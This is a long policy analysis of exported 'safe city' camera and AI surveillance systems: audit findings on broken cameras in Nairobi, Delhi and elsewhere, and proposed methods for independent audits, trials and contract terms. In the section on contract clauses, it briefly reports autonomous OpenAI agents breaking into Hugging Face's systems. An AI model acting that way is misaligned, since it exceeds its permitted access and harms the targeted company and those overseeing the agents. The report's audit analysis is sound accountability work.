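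In September 2012, a Kenyan ministry gave the contract for Nairobi County's traffic cameras to the Chinese company Nanjing Les Information Technology. These cameras are separate from the police system that Huawei and Safaricom built. Nairobi News' *Sh437m CCTV project in Nairobi's CBD a massive flop* reports that 26 of the 42 cameras did not work, according to the county assembly's accounts committee. The project had cost KSh437 million, or about KSh10 million per camera, although the price also covered a control centre and software.

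Kenya's Auditor General had already called the project a total failure in the 2015/16 audit. The control centre lacked equipment to communicate with several camera sites, and nobody had told the auditors whether the cameras could read number plates. A county official blamed the national government, which had never handed the project over, and said the contractor was responsible for maintenance. So the county could not repair the cameras even though its residents relied on them. The Auditor General concluded from the equipment, not from crime figures, that the system could not be relied on to improve security.

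Delhi's government found a smaller proportion of faults in a much larger network. According to The Tatva, internal checks found that more than 32,000 of some 264,000 cameras, about 12%, were not working, and that contractors had never installed another 15,000 approved cameras. The government ordered an outside technical audit of installation, contracts, working order and video storage. That list does not include the effect on crime, although the scheme was meant to make streets and markets safer.

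India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has examined the Delhi police's own cameras. *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, posted on the forum of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, summarises the audit. The police had installed 4,100 cameras over ten years and spent about Rs 2.3 billion on them. In 2018–19, the central command centre could view only 22% to 48% of them on the days checked, because of broken cameras or network faults.

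The auditors also found that the police had 11% fewer officers than they were supposed to have, which matters a great deal for active monitoring. The shortage was worse in districts with more crime, because the police had favoured areas where many officials and politicians live or work. Unlike other Indian cities, Delhi had also included no measures such as community policing or training in its request for Safe City money.

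India's auditors also made one of the few official assessments of crime-prediction software. In December 2015, Delhi Police agreed to develop a crime mapping and prediction system with a research institute of the Indian space agency. It was due by December 2018, but the partners never finished it and abandoned its planned objectives. The auditors called its usefulness questionable. Without a working product, they could not assess how well its predictions would have worked. The system was also developed in India rather than imported.

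### What Australian auditors could see

Australian auditors had the files that their Mauritian colleagues lacked, but still found little evidence about results. The ACT Audit Office's *Management of Closed-Circuit Television Systems* (2021) examined cameras in public places, on buses and in libraries in the Australian Capital Territory, the area around Canberra. Government agencies there run at least 4,800 cameras.

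The territory's own rules covered most of what a good evaluation needs. Its code of practice requires agencies to assess the need for cameras before installing them and prompts them to compare costs with benefits. An Australian standard also calls for an annual report on the system's impact on the level and types of crime in the area it covers. The auditors found no cost-benefit analyses or annual reviews for any of the systems. In February 2020, two departments proposed 30 more public cameras, along with new ones for buses, without describing the size of the problem, any alternatives they had considered or the benefits they expected.

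The transport department had never published an annual report on its cameras. The justice department published its first for 2019–20, which counted how often police used the footage but did not assess crime or record whether the footage had helped identify or arrest anyone. Police had asked for bus footage 279 times in three years, which suggests they found it useful. A count of the cases in which it led to an arrest would have been a much better measure, and probably easy to produce.

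The audit office reported these gaps but did not estimate the effect on crime. Auditors usually examine how well departments manage and measure their work instead of doing it for them, so a government can buy cameras, ignore its own rule on measuring crime, undergo a thorough audit, and still not know whether the cameras work.

*Security and Privacy of Surveillance Technologies in Public Places* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2018) examined whether five local councils with more than 1,100 cameras kept footage secure and protected privacy. The audit did not cover the police, who were the main users of the street cameras. All five councils let staff share logins on some of their systems, and some kept no log of who had used them. The councils said they had never found any misuse, but the auditors replied that with such weak controls, this was not strong evidence that none had happened.

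By the same reasoning, a police force that never compares areas with and without cameras will never find that its cameras have failed to reduce crime. The auditors recommended regular evaluations of the street cameras. They also said that the oversight committees rarely met and mostly discussed camera locations and whether the equipment worked.

Western Australia's audit did report an effect on crime. According to Government News, an Australian trade publication, the acting auditor general, Glen Clarke, found a 50% fall in assaults on trains and a similar fall in disorderly conduct in targeted parts of Bunbury. Clarke credited police responses to what the cameras showed, which fits the evidence on active monitoring. But Government News mentions no comparison group. The Bunbury areas were presumably targeted because they had a lot of disorder, so regression to the mean probably accounts for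 some of the fall there. The fall on trains is also much larger than one would expect from the controlled studies.

The same audit found that Perth and Stirling had no formal agreements with the police, which made it harder to assess whether their cameras were effective. It also found that the police register of cameras, set up in 2009 to help investigators find footage quickly, was unusable because so many entries were missing or wrong. Even a rich state with good auditors struggled to keep a list of where its cameras were, and evaluators can do little without one.

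Auditors in New South Wales were more positive, finding that the state police force's main technology investments were helping to improve policing. But they also thought a force-wide approach would track the benefits more meaningfully, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Police gets mixed report card in tech upgrade audit*.

### What courts and information requests brought out

Inquiries into deaths have produced some of the most useful facts about exported systems. Rex Masai, a 29-year-old, was shot during protests in central Nairobi in June 2024. At the September 2026 inquest into his death, Andrews Kipchumba Limo, a technical officer at the police command centre, testified that only about 20% of the police cameras in Nairobi had worked since 2019 (Gitonga, 2026, *Rex Masai inquest exposes Nairobi's crippled CCTV network*). The camera on the street where Masai was shot was offline that day,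 and the police had no footage of the protests, although investigators asked for it within weeks.

Limo said that construction of an expressway had destroyed the fibre-optic cables, and that the maintenance contract had ended in 2019, leaving no technicians to make repairs. About 80% of the cameras had worked before then. Limo denied that the police switched cameras off during protests. The explanation rests on Limo's sworn testimony alone, since apparently nobody outside the police has inspected the network.

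Most of Nairobi's cameras were off between 2020 and 2023, so the rise in recorded crime over that period is weak evidence that surveillance failed. It is also weak evidence that crime rose because the cameras had stopped working, since recorded crime had already jumped in 2017, when most cameras were presumably still on, and 2020 was a pandemic year with a curfew.

If a working camera cuts crime around it by 13%, the average in the controlled studies, and only one in five works, the average cut across all sites would be less than 3%. The cut could be larger for a while if thieves cannot tell which cameras are broken. The police could measure the actual effect by comparing crime on streets that lost their cameras, such as Moi Avenue and Kimathi Street, with crime in places where cameras kept working, such as the area around the OTC bus stop. They would need monthly crime counts for each street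 from before 2019, which they have not published.

In Mauritius, a judicial inquiry into the death of Soopramanien Kistnen, an agent of the governing party, exposed confusion over who held the footage. Jugnauth had told parliament that the police controlled it. Police witnesses named Mauritius Telecom instead, and the company then announced that the data was on servers at the Government Online Centre, under the technology ministry. A few months later, the auditors reported that there was still no final agreement on hosting the servers, which may help explain the confusion.

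*Good for nothing!*, an opinion column in L'Express, says the court heard that there was no Safe City footage of the case. The column suggests a cover-up, but it also mentions a simpler possible explanation, that the system keeps footage for no more than 30 days, so investigators who ask later will find nothing. The Australian Capital Territory has the same limit. Such a limit protects privacy but makes the cameras less useful for crimes that take weeks to come to light.

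Requests under information laws can also reveal whether cameras work. *Delhi's 'Safe City' drive* (Niyogi 2025) is based on the police's reply to a request from journalists at the newspaper Patriot. The police said they had 19,431 cameras, including 10,000 from the Safe City project. In Shahdara district, only 32 of 1,558 cameras worked. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, said almost none of the Safe City cameras were in use because the police had not yet trained people to operate them.

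The officer's account conflicts with the official reply. If all 10,000 Safe City cameras were idle, the whole city could have had at most 9,431 working cameras, but eight districts alone reported 10,178. The officer may have exaggerated, but more likely the districts counted a camera as working if it had power and sent a picture, whether or not anybody used it. An auditor who asks only whether cameras work could easily get the same misleading answer.

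Snatchings and robberies fell sharply in Delhi while those cameras were idle. In the first three months of 2025, the police recorded 1,199 snatchings, down 38% from 1,925 in the same months of 2024, and robberies fell by 26%. They credited more patrols, night surveillance and stricter enforcement. If the police had finished the training a few months earlier and switched on the Safe City cameras in January, a supplier could have cited official figures to claim that the cameras cut snatching by 38%.

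Privacy regulators can demand documents too, but they mainly check whether the law was followed. A city in British Columbia, Canada, began testing intersection cameras in February 2025, solely to collect footage for the police. The Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order F26-01* examines, among other things, whether the city had properly told people why it was collecting their information and under what authority. A regulator can decide that without finding out whether the cameras helped solve any crimes.

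Outside investigators without legal powers have to rely on what the police choose to release. Ahmed (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of "Safe City" Initiatives in Pakistan*, found that only one of the country's safe city programmes, Punjab's, published any results. These appeared irregularly, in press releases that news outlets reprinted almost word for word. The Punjab authority reported issuing 1.98 million electronic traffic fines in 2020 and collecting Rs 192.73 million. Ahmed points out that nobody can tell whether this is a good result without knowing how many offences drivers committed or how many of the fines they paid. The authority also gives students, athletes and musicians guided tours of its control room, but visitors learn very little about crime from them.

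Residents can at least check where a camera points. Sookun's *Mauritius Safe City Project* describes one pointed at the sky beside a school and a pedestrian crossing. If volunteers surveyed a few hundred cameras, they would learn more about the network than from one photograph, but not whether the cameras were recording. Outsiders have come closest to measuring the effect on crime when they could get police counts, as in CSIS's check of Huawei's Kenyan claim and the São Paulo study of face matching.

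### Why audits rarely get as far as crime

The table lists what each audit or official check examined. "None reported" means that the published accounts of it mention no findings about crime.

| System | Who examined it | Money | Working order | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | National Audit Office | Partly, without the contracts | Yes | None reported |
| Quetta | Provincial auditors and accounts committee | Yes | Yes | One abduction cited |
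| Nairobi County traffic cameras | Auditor General and county committee | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Delhi government cameras | The government itself | Outside audit ordered | Yes | None reported |
| Delhi Police cameras | Comptroller and Auditor General | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Australian Capital Territory | ACT Audit Office | No cost-benefit analysis existed | Yes | Found that agencies had not assessed it |
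| Victorian councils | Victorian Auditor-General's Office | No | Mainly security and privacy | None reported |
| Western Australia | Acting auditor general | Funding decisions | Yes | Falls reported, no comparison group |

Lack of access explains only some of the gaps in the last column. Auditors compare what happened with something written down, such as a contract, a budget or a law. They can check a contract for 2,000 camera sites by counting the sites, but they can check a promise of a safer city only if it specifies the types of crime, the area, the period and the comparison. The Australian Capital Territory had a written standard that mentioned crime, so its auditors could establish that nobody had met it.

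To measure the effect on crime, auditors also need street-level crime counts from before installation and records of when each camera was installed and when it broke. These data may no longer exist by the time the audit starts. Auditors also need a statistician to estimate how much crime would have occurred without the cameras, but many audit teams consist mainly of accountants and lawyers.

Auditors' findings about money and equipment are therefore poor evidence of whether cameras reduced crime. Quetta's working cameras may have deterred some thieves even if the contract went to the wrong bidder. The Australian Capital Territory stored its footage carefully, but its cameras may have prevented no crime. Whether cameras work matters more than how they were bought, because a camera that has been broken for years cannot help much. But even a network in which 88% of cameras work, like the Delhi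 government's, could have a large effect on crime or none.

These cases are also unlikely to be typical. Auditors tend to pick projects that are already in trouble, and newspapers tend to report the worst findings, so Nairobi's 20% is probably not the norm for exported systems. But some governments that buy these systems let no auditor or court examine them in public, and their cameras may be in worse condition than Nairobi's.

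## How an independent audit could work where oversight is weak

An independent audit is done by people whom neither the seller nor the police can direct, dismiss or silence. Few AI systems in importing countries have had one. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Its publisher, Eticas Foundation, carries out such audits and would gain from more demand for them. But even twice that count would be small next to the 234 algorithms that researchers have documented in Latin America's public sector alone.

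Where oversight is weak, an auditor should expect the police to refuse some requests. The auditor can prepare by splitting the audit into four questions, from easiest to hardest, and planning a substitute for each source that the police control.

| Question | Data needed | Who holds them | Substitute if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system there and working? | Camera sites, installation dates, fault logs, control-room rosters | Police, supplier, network operator | Street counts, archived street photographs, maintenance and electricity payments |
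| Does it identify correctly? | Settings, watchlist length, alerts, results of stops | Police, software company | Walk-past tests with volunteers, court files, tests of the same product elsewhere |
| Does crime fall because of it? | Crime reports and emergency calls by date and street | Police, emergency service | Household victim surveys, hospital injury records, insurance claims |
| What harm does it do? | Log of searches, stops by group, complaints | Police, complaints body | Court-ordered examinations, lawyers' records, surveys of how residents behave |

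### Is the system there and working?

Suppose a contract lists 2,000 camera sites. On the morning of the test, the auditor picks 100 of them at random and sends someone to each with a newly written number on a card. The control room then has five minutes to read the number from the camera feed and report it by phone. A correct answer shows that the camera has power, the network transmits the picture and someone on duty can operate the system. If 60 of the 100 sites pass, the 95% range for the whole network is about 50% to 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish a healthy network from one like Nairobi's. If the police learn the sample a week ahead, they can repair those cameras before the test, and the result will mostly reflect the repairs.

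Auditors can also count cameras without anyone's permission, at least where photographing them is legal. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, trained software to spot cameras in Google's street images and had people check every detection. They applied it to 1.6 million images from 16 cities and scaled up the result:

estimated cameras = confirmed cameras ÷ (share of the roadside photographed × share of cameras the software finds)

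The camera-detection software found 63% of the cameras in a test set. If the images covered 40% of a city's roadside and people confirmed 100 of its detections, the estimated citywide total would be 100 ÷ (0.40 × 0.63), or about 400 roadside cameras.

This method cannot show who owns a camera or whether it works. Its results also depend on the age of the images. Because of a coding error, Sheng and colleagues used the oldest available image at each location instead of the newest. But old images can help an auditor estimate when a camera appeared, because Google's archive goes back to 2007 and pictures from different years can be compared. If the police refuse to release installation dates, an auditor could use these rough dates to study the cameras' effect on crime.

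### Does it identify people correctly?

In a walk-past test, the police add volunteers' pictures to the watchlist, and the volunteers walk past the cameras at times the operators do not know. If 100 volunteers walk past once each, the margin of error is about six points either way for a true positive rate of 89% and about ten points for a rate of 51%. These margins are small enough to tell the two rates apart, and British researchers measured both for the same company's software. Repeat walks by the same people add less information than walks by new volunteers, because software tends to succeed or fail repeatedly with the same face. Number-plate readers are easier to test, because volunteers can drive past in their own cars.

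False alerts are too rare to measure with volunteers. If a system produces no false alerts in n independent passes by people not on the watchlist, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the level British guidance suggests, would therefore take about 3,000 such passes without a false alert. The auditor instead needs the police log of alerts from ordinary crowds, the number of people on the watchlist and the result of each identity check.

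The auditor should also ask for results at the alert threshold the police use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 0.94 on a standard measure of how well it ranked children by risk, but at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children it was meant to find.

A walk-past test gives the auditor black-box access, meaning they see only the system's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the most advanced AI models, distinguishes this from white-box access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as source code and training data. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers usually get black-box access, while a company's own staff may see everything.

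How much access to a system's internals matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much each could see. For auditors estimating how differently a system treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internals. For those detecting whether a developer had passed off the system's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive. Both experiments used tiny classifiers, so the results are only a rough guide to face matching. They suggest that extra walk-past tests can make up for sealed software only if the police are honest.

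Police could easily cheat on a test by lowering the match threshold that day, shortening the watchlist, or telling operators which faces to expect. An auditor can make this harder by choosing test days at random and comparing alerts per thousand passers-by on those days with the rate on other days. A record of every change to the settings would be better still, and a seller can hand that over more easily than its source code.

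If the police refuse to add volunteers to the watchlist, the auditor has to work from the cases that reach lawyers and courts. These will include few of the people officers stopped by mistake and released in the street. Tests of the same product elsewhere, like the National Physical Laboratory's, provide evidence about the software but not about the local cameras, lighting or watchlist.

### Does crime fall because of it?

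Researchers in Ecuador had both police reports and emergency calls by location, but an auditor elsewhere may get neither.

Victim surveys measure crime without relying on the police. Interviewers ask a random sample of residents whether anyone robbed or burgled them in the past year, and where. The samples must be large because most people are not victims. In Lahore, about one resident in eight was. If cameras cut that rate by 13%, a survey would need about 6,100 people in areas with cameras, and as many in areas without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If cameras cut it by 46%, about 410 in each group would be enough. In practice, surveys need larger samples because neighbours tend to have similar experiences. In a city centre, interviewers should also question traders and commuters.

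Hospitals count injuries whether or not the victim calls the police, and an official who can lower the police count will find it much harder to lower the hospital count of stab wounds as well. Auditors can use hospital records to test claims about violence but not about pickpocketing, and some victims may stay away if they expect to meet officers there. Insurers are a good source on car theft because they have a financial reason to record claims carefully. But in many cities only richer people have insurance, and insurers often ask for a police report before they pay, so their figures are not fully independent of the police.

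### Drawing lots for the order of installation

A city that buys thousands of cameras cannot install them all at once, so some neighbourhoods have to wait. If officials draw lots to decide which ones, they get a randomised trial almost free. Uruguay's interior ministry used lots in its trial of PredPol, and a camera trial could work like this:

1. The police list every site where they want a camera, and nobody can change the list afterwards. They can install cameras at the few most urgent sites immediately and leave those out of the trial.
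2. The auditor draws lots in public to decide which half of the remaining sites get cameras in the first year and which get them in the second.
3. Before the first camera goes up, the auditor publishes an analysis plan. It fixes the crimes to count, the distance from the camera, the length of the trial and the statistical test.
4. During the first year, the auditor checks that the cameras went up in the right places and work, and also counts crime in the surrounding streets to look for displacement.
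5. The auditor publishes the result on a date set in advance, whatever it is.

The analysis plan prevents the auditor, the police or the seller from choosing the most flattering figure later. If a system does nothing and somebody tests 20 types of crime separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall by luck. Medicine had the same problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large publicly funded heart trials, in which 57% reported a positive result before researchers had to register their trials in advance and 8% did afterwards. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the drop.

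Cities that already have cameras can run randomised trials too, because many of their cameras are broken and could be repaired in a random order. If Nairobi did this, the streets still waiting for repairs would serve as the comparison group. A city could also switch face matching or behaviour alerts on and off at random in different districts while the cameras kept running. That would measure what the AI adds to the cameras, which most existing studies cannot do. Each period would have to last months, because an arrest made while the AI is on can prevent crime long after it is switched off.

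### How many sites a trial needs

The number of sites depends on the size of the effect the trial is looking for. For a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the usual formula is

sites per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (difference in crimes per site)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Suppose sites average 10 robberies a year, with a variance of 30. If robberies happened at random at the same rate everywhere, the variance would be 10, so the other 20 comes from differences between busy and quiet sites.

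| Effect | Robberies prevented per site per year | Sites needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4.6 | 23 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 53 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 118 |
| 13% | 1.3 | about 280 |
| 5% | 0.5 | about 1,900 |

A small trial can test a seller's claim of a very large effect. If cameras cut robbery by 46%, a trial with 46 sites would probably detect it, while detecting a 13% cut would take about 560 sites.

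The small trial would be much less informative if the true effect were a 13% fall in crime. Even if it found exactly that, its 95% range would run from a 45% fall to a 19% rise, which would just rule out the seller's figure but leave open whether the cameras did anything. The trial would have only about a 13% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and any significant estimate would be at least 32%, overstating the effect more than twofold in the seller's favour. The city should therefore use the small trial to test the seller's claim, not to estimate what the cameras achieve.

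If the differences between busy and quiet sites persist from year to year, adjusting for crime counts from the year before installation cuts the number of sites needed per group from 280 to about 155. If a fifth of the cameras are out of order, a 13% effect shrinks to about 10%, and the trial needs about 435 sites per group without that adjustment.

Sites also need to be far enough apart that displaced crime does not reach the comparison group. The Ecuador study found extra crime up to 500 metres from a camera, so sites should be at least a kilometre apart. At that distance, 46 sites need about 36 square kilometres and 560 need about 440, which is more than many cities have. A city without enough space could randomly assign whole neighbourhoods instead, though it would then have fewer units to compare.

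### What harm does it do?

The most serious misuse may happen in a system that works accurately. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed the police to use face recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations challenged the system in court. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, technical examinations that the court ordered in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the courts ruled the system unconstitutional. The examiners needed the record of who had searched for whom, because no accuracy test would have found these searches.

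*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, to make such records harder to falsify. An independent "Recorder" would control a firewall around a city's camera software. To get any result out, an operator would have to declare which cameras and times it covered and for what purpose. The Recorder would check the declaration against the rules and log the decision, without seeing the footage. A dishonest operator could still claim to be looking for a missing child, so the scheme also needs unannounced audits that compare declarations with what operators released.

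Fujii's scheme deters misuse only if the expected punishment outweighs the expected benefit. If auditors check 2% of searches, the penalty must be more than 50 times the benefit. The scheme cannot detect searches that bypass the firewall, the police might gain control of the Recorder, and if the rules are discriminatory, the system will enforce them. Fujii thinks a judicial body could run the scheme, but this is hard to imagine where courts already defer to the police.

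Random checks can also miss the searches that matter most. If 10 out of 15,000 searches targeted journalists, an auditor who examined 300 at random would have an 18% chance of finding one or more of them. Auditors should also search the log for particular people, such as reporters, judges and opposition politicians.

Other harms would not appear in a system's logs, since people may avoid a square, a clinic or a protest because of the cameras. Fujii counts residents as accepting surveillance only if they say so, can give a good reason and have not changed their behaviour, because people who cannot avoid the cameras may just be resigned to them. His earlier experiment put 11 cameras on streetlight poles in an area with 2,218 households. Residents gave positive opinions, but the experiment did not measure whether they behaved differently. In a randomised rollout, interviewers could ask residents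 about their routes and meetings in areas with and without cameras, although this comparison would miss a fear of surveillance that affects the whole city.

### Who could do it

Supreme audit institutions have the strongest legal powers, at least on paper. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint report by the OECD and a body that supports public auditors in developing countries, draws on a 2023 survey of 166 supreme audit institutions. Only 44% said they had timely and unrestricted access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017. A summary box in the same report gives the 2023 figure as 46%. Fourteen percent had no freedom to publish their reports. Mauritius's secret contracts were therefore an example of a common problem, though they were unusually well documented.

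Public auditors now have plenty of guidance on AI. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit*, published in May 2026, covers systems bought from outside suppliers as well as those developed in-house. Auditors using it check whether a system has a demonstrable benefit that justifies its costs and risks. In its worked example, officials decide at the planning stage that recruitment software must sort at least 90% of applications correctly. Testing then shows 85% accuracy, so an auditor would know to ask about the shortfall. A police force could likewise write down, before buying a system, how far robbery should fall and within what distance of a camera.

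Britain's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced an AI audit catalogue that covers data quality, testing before launch and monitoring in live use. *AI Auditing*, by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, proposes a similar framework and recommends that auditors work with other disciplines. An earlier article by Brand and Hoffmann, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (2025), was also written for supreme audit institutions. Tools like these should help most with the questions about equipment, accuracy and misuse, and less with the effect on crime.

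Auditors in several countries can also work together, so that no single government controls the final report. Israel's state audit office coordinated a joint audit by 12 European institutions of their governments' readiness for AI (SAI Israel, 2026). Albania, which is buying the school surveillance system in Tirana, took part. A similar audit of safe city systems would be better led by a country whose companies do not sell them.

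Lenders have the most leverage because they can withhold money, but they also want their loans to look successful. The Inter-American Development Bank both finances projects and rates the evidence for them. Its page on Montevideo's cameras, *Safe City*, calls the programme "promising" based on a study it describes as "experimental". That study used difference-in-differences, and the cameras were not randomly assigned. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding AI. A government that disliked such a condition could borrow from another lender, so it would work best if several lenders adopted it together.

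An audit could pair foreign researchers, who can publish what local ones cannot, with local researchers, who know the streets, the language and the police. The danger is that the foreign researchers keep control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that local teams who designed the tests but did not control the computers, data or funding never had more than partial independence. Kenya's AI safety institute, for example, built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili for a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, but there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. In a camera audit, the local university should hold a copy of the data, have the right to publish alone and have enough money to repeat the surveys after the foreign researchers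 leave.

### Paying and protecting auditors

An auditor chosen and paid by the seller or the police has a reason to please them. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hire the firms that measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated 20% of the visits to check the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

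Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of readings for airborne particles were just below the legal limit, but in repeat measurements only 19% were. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors still misreported readings, but much less. Factories under the new system also polluted less, with one measure of water pollution about half as high as under the old one. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

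A separate part of the experiment roughly doubled government inspections, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that inspections alone were too far removed from any penalty. Camera audits could have the same weakness, because few importing countries have anyone who can shut down a police surveillance system, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a factory.

Central payment could work for surveillance too, if lenders and cities paid into a fund and someone outside the police chose the auditor at random. Protecting that auditor is harder. Only 43% of supreme audit institutions in the 2023 survey could appeal to a top court against interference. Their international support body can respond when a government threatens one, and it opened 18 such cases between 2018 and 2025. Nine were in Europe, five in Africa and four in Latin America. About 20% of institutions in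 Asia and the Arab states reported limits on their access to information, but none of the cases came from there, perhaps because the auditors under the most pressure are the least able to ask for help.

OECD/IDI also found that a good reputation protects auditors because it makes attacking them politically damaging. An audit office might therefore start with something residents can see, such as broken cameras, before it challenges a crime figure that a minister has announced.

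### What to write into the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract has to provide most of an auditor's access. Four clauses matter most.

The contract's confidentiality clause should exempt the supreme audit institution, the courts, parliament and any evaluator the lender appoints. The exemption should also cover unannounced visits and tests with volunteers. Narrow terms can make access nearly useless. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The three researchers were limited to six days and seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

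**Data export.** Every day, the supplier should send records of camera faults, setting changes, alerts and dispatch times to a body outside the police, in a format that other software can read. A daily copy makes it harder to alter the records later. It also lets the city change supplier without losing past records, which would have helped Lahore when its supplier stopped work.

The contract should fix a publication date before anybody knows the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas completed audits of the child-welfare system and of a national job-matching system, but neither report was published. Its audit of a Brazilian hospital system was published, and it was the less alarming of the two audits they compare. If the police refuse access, the auditor should be free to publish the refusal. After failing to get access to a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana,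 Amnesty International published its method and its human rights findings.

A city can tie part of the payment to the results of a trial. Suppose it holds back US$20 million of a US$100 million price, and the seller claims the system will cut robbery by 46%. If the trial finds a 13% cut, the seller gets 13/46 of the money held back, or about US$5.7 million. A seller who doubts its own figure will ask for a lower one before signing, which reveals that doubt to the city. The payment should never depend on police-recorded crime alone, because the seller would then profit whenever officers failed to register a robbery. The trial must also be large, or much of the payment will depend on chance.

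### Objections

Police can falsify crime data, but a randomised trial can still measure the percentage change in crime correctly if they do so equally in both groups. If officers register only half of all robberies everywhere, the percentage difference between areas with and without the new cameras stays the same. The result is wrong if officers register fewer robberies only near the cameras. If they left out an extra 10% there, a useless system would appear to cut robbery by 10%. Auditors could adapt the repeat visits from Gujarat by phoning a random sample of emergency callers and asking whether the police took a report. If victims near the cameras are more likely to say that the police took no report, the recorded fall is partly false.

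Retaliation is a harder problem. A local interviewer may lose a job or go to prison, while a foreign professor may lose a visa. Local partners should therefore decide which methods are too dangerous, and the foreign team can do work that doesn't require anyone on the street, such as counting cameras in archived images. In some countries even a victim survey will be too risky, because interviewers would be asking residents about police failures. No audit design can remove that risk, so auditors should be willing to do only part of the audit or none of it.

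An audit can also make a repressive system look respectable. A government could advertise a good accuracy score while using the same software to find protesters, and better accuracy would make them easier to find. Counting broken cameras or checking a crime claim gives the government little help, but a walk-past test can show it how to improve the system. The test also gives the police pictures of the volunteers' faces, so police cadets, whose pictures the force probably already has, would be safer subjects than members of the public. A sensible rule is to run accuracy tests only if the police open the search log first, and to publish the findings on harm and accuracy in the same document.

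An audit could cost little compared with the system it tests. At an invented price of US$15 per interview, a victim survey big enough to test a 46% claim would cost about US$12,000, and one for a 13% effect about US$183,000. Even at ten times that price, the larger survey would cost about 1% of Kenya's US$165 million contract. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that small teams did all their audits on modest budgets.

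The harm from delaying cameras may exceed the cost of the audit. If cameras prevent 1.3 robberies per site per year, making 280 sites wait a year would allow about 360 robberies that they would have stopped. That is a fair argument against a trial in a city that could install every camera at once. In most cities some sites would have to wait anyway, and drawing lots only changes which ones.

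## What the gap between claims and evidence implies

Huawei advertised a 46% cut in crime, while controlled studies of police cameras find an average cut of about 13%. Buyers could test such claims cheaply before paying, but they rarely do. The right remedy depends on why the gap exists. If sellers exaggerate, someone should regulate their claims, but a repair budget would do more good if the cameras are broken.

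### Why the claims and the evidence differ

Several explanations could be true at once, but each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What studies and audits have found |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers exaggerate | Sellers' figures far above independent estimates | 46% advertised, 12–20% in careful Latin American studies |
| Systems are broken or unwatched | Crime falls at first, then recovers | This pattern in Lahore, but a large fall in Medellín with few operators |
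| The benefit is in solving crimes | More cases solved, little change in crime | Small gains from cameras, a larger one from Milan's robbery software |
| Good evaluations are rare | Careful studies find effects that nobody had measured | True of cameras in Latin America, not of face matching in São Paulo |
| Buyers want something else | Purchases follow politics, and nobody measures crime | Mixed |

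One way to tell whether sellers believe their own figures is to compare their advertising with their contracts. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, describes a November 2018 agreement for Huawei and a Chinese construction company to build a 12,000-camera system in the Philippines. The agreement aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. The crime target was about a third of the 46% cut that Huawei had been advertising for two years, and close to the average in the controlled studies. The two crime figures may not cover the same kind of area, and one contract is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that the negotiators expected much less than Huawei advertised.

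Broken cameras can explain disappointing results after a few years, but most of Nairobi's were presumably still on when recorded crime jumped in 2017.

Cameras help solve crimes, but the benefit is small. If they raise the chance of solving a nearby case from 10% to 12%, a city with 5,000 crimes a year near its cameras would solve about 100 more of them. Sellers mostly advertise crime prevention, which is much harder to prove.

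The gap between claims and evidence is certainly due in part to a lack of good evaluations. In 2020, Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent". Researchers have since studied individual cities, but nobody seems to have published a cross-country study of the effect on crime. Police forces record theft and robbery too differently for easy comparison. Homicide is easier to compare, but most studies find that cameras do little to reduce violence, so a cross-country study of homicide could miss a real reduction in other crimes.

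### What buyers want

Nairobi's system followed the September 2013 attack in which al-Shabaab militants killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping complex. The attack put politicians under extreme pressure to respond, according to Coda Story. Politicians can present a new command centre as a response as soon as it opens, whether or not it later reduces crimes such as pickpocketing. Coda Story's writer adds that the cameras seem to have little effect, and has never heard of a robber who saw one and walked away. That is weak evidence, because nobody would notice a thief who avoided the street altogether.

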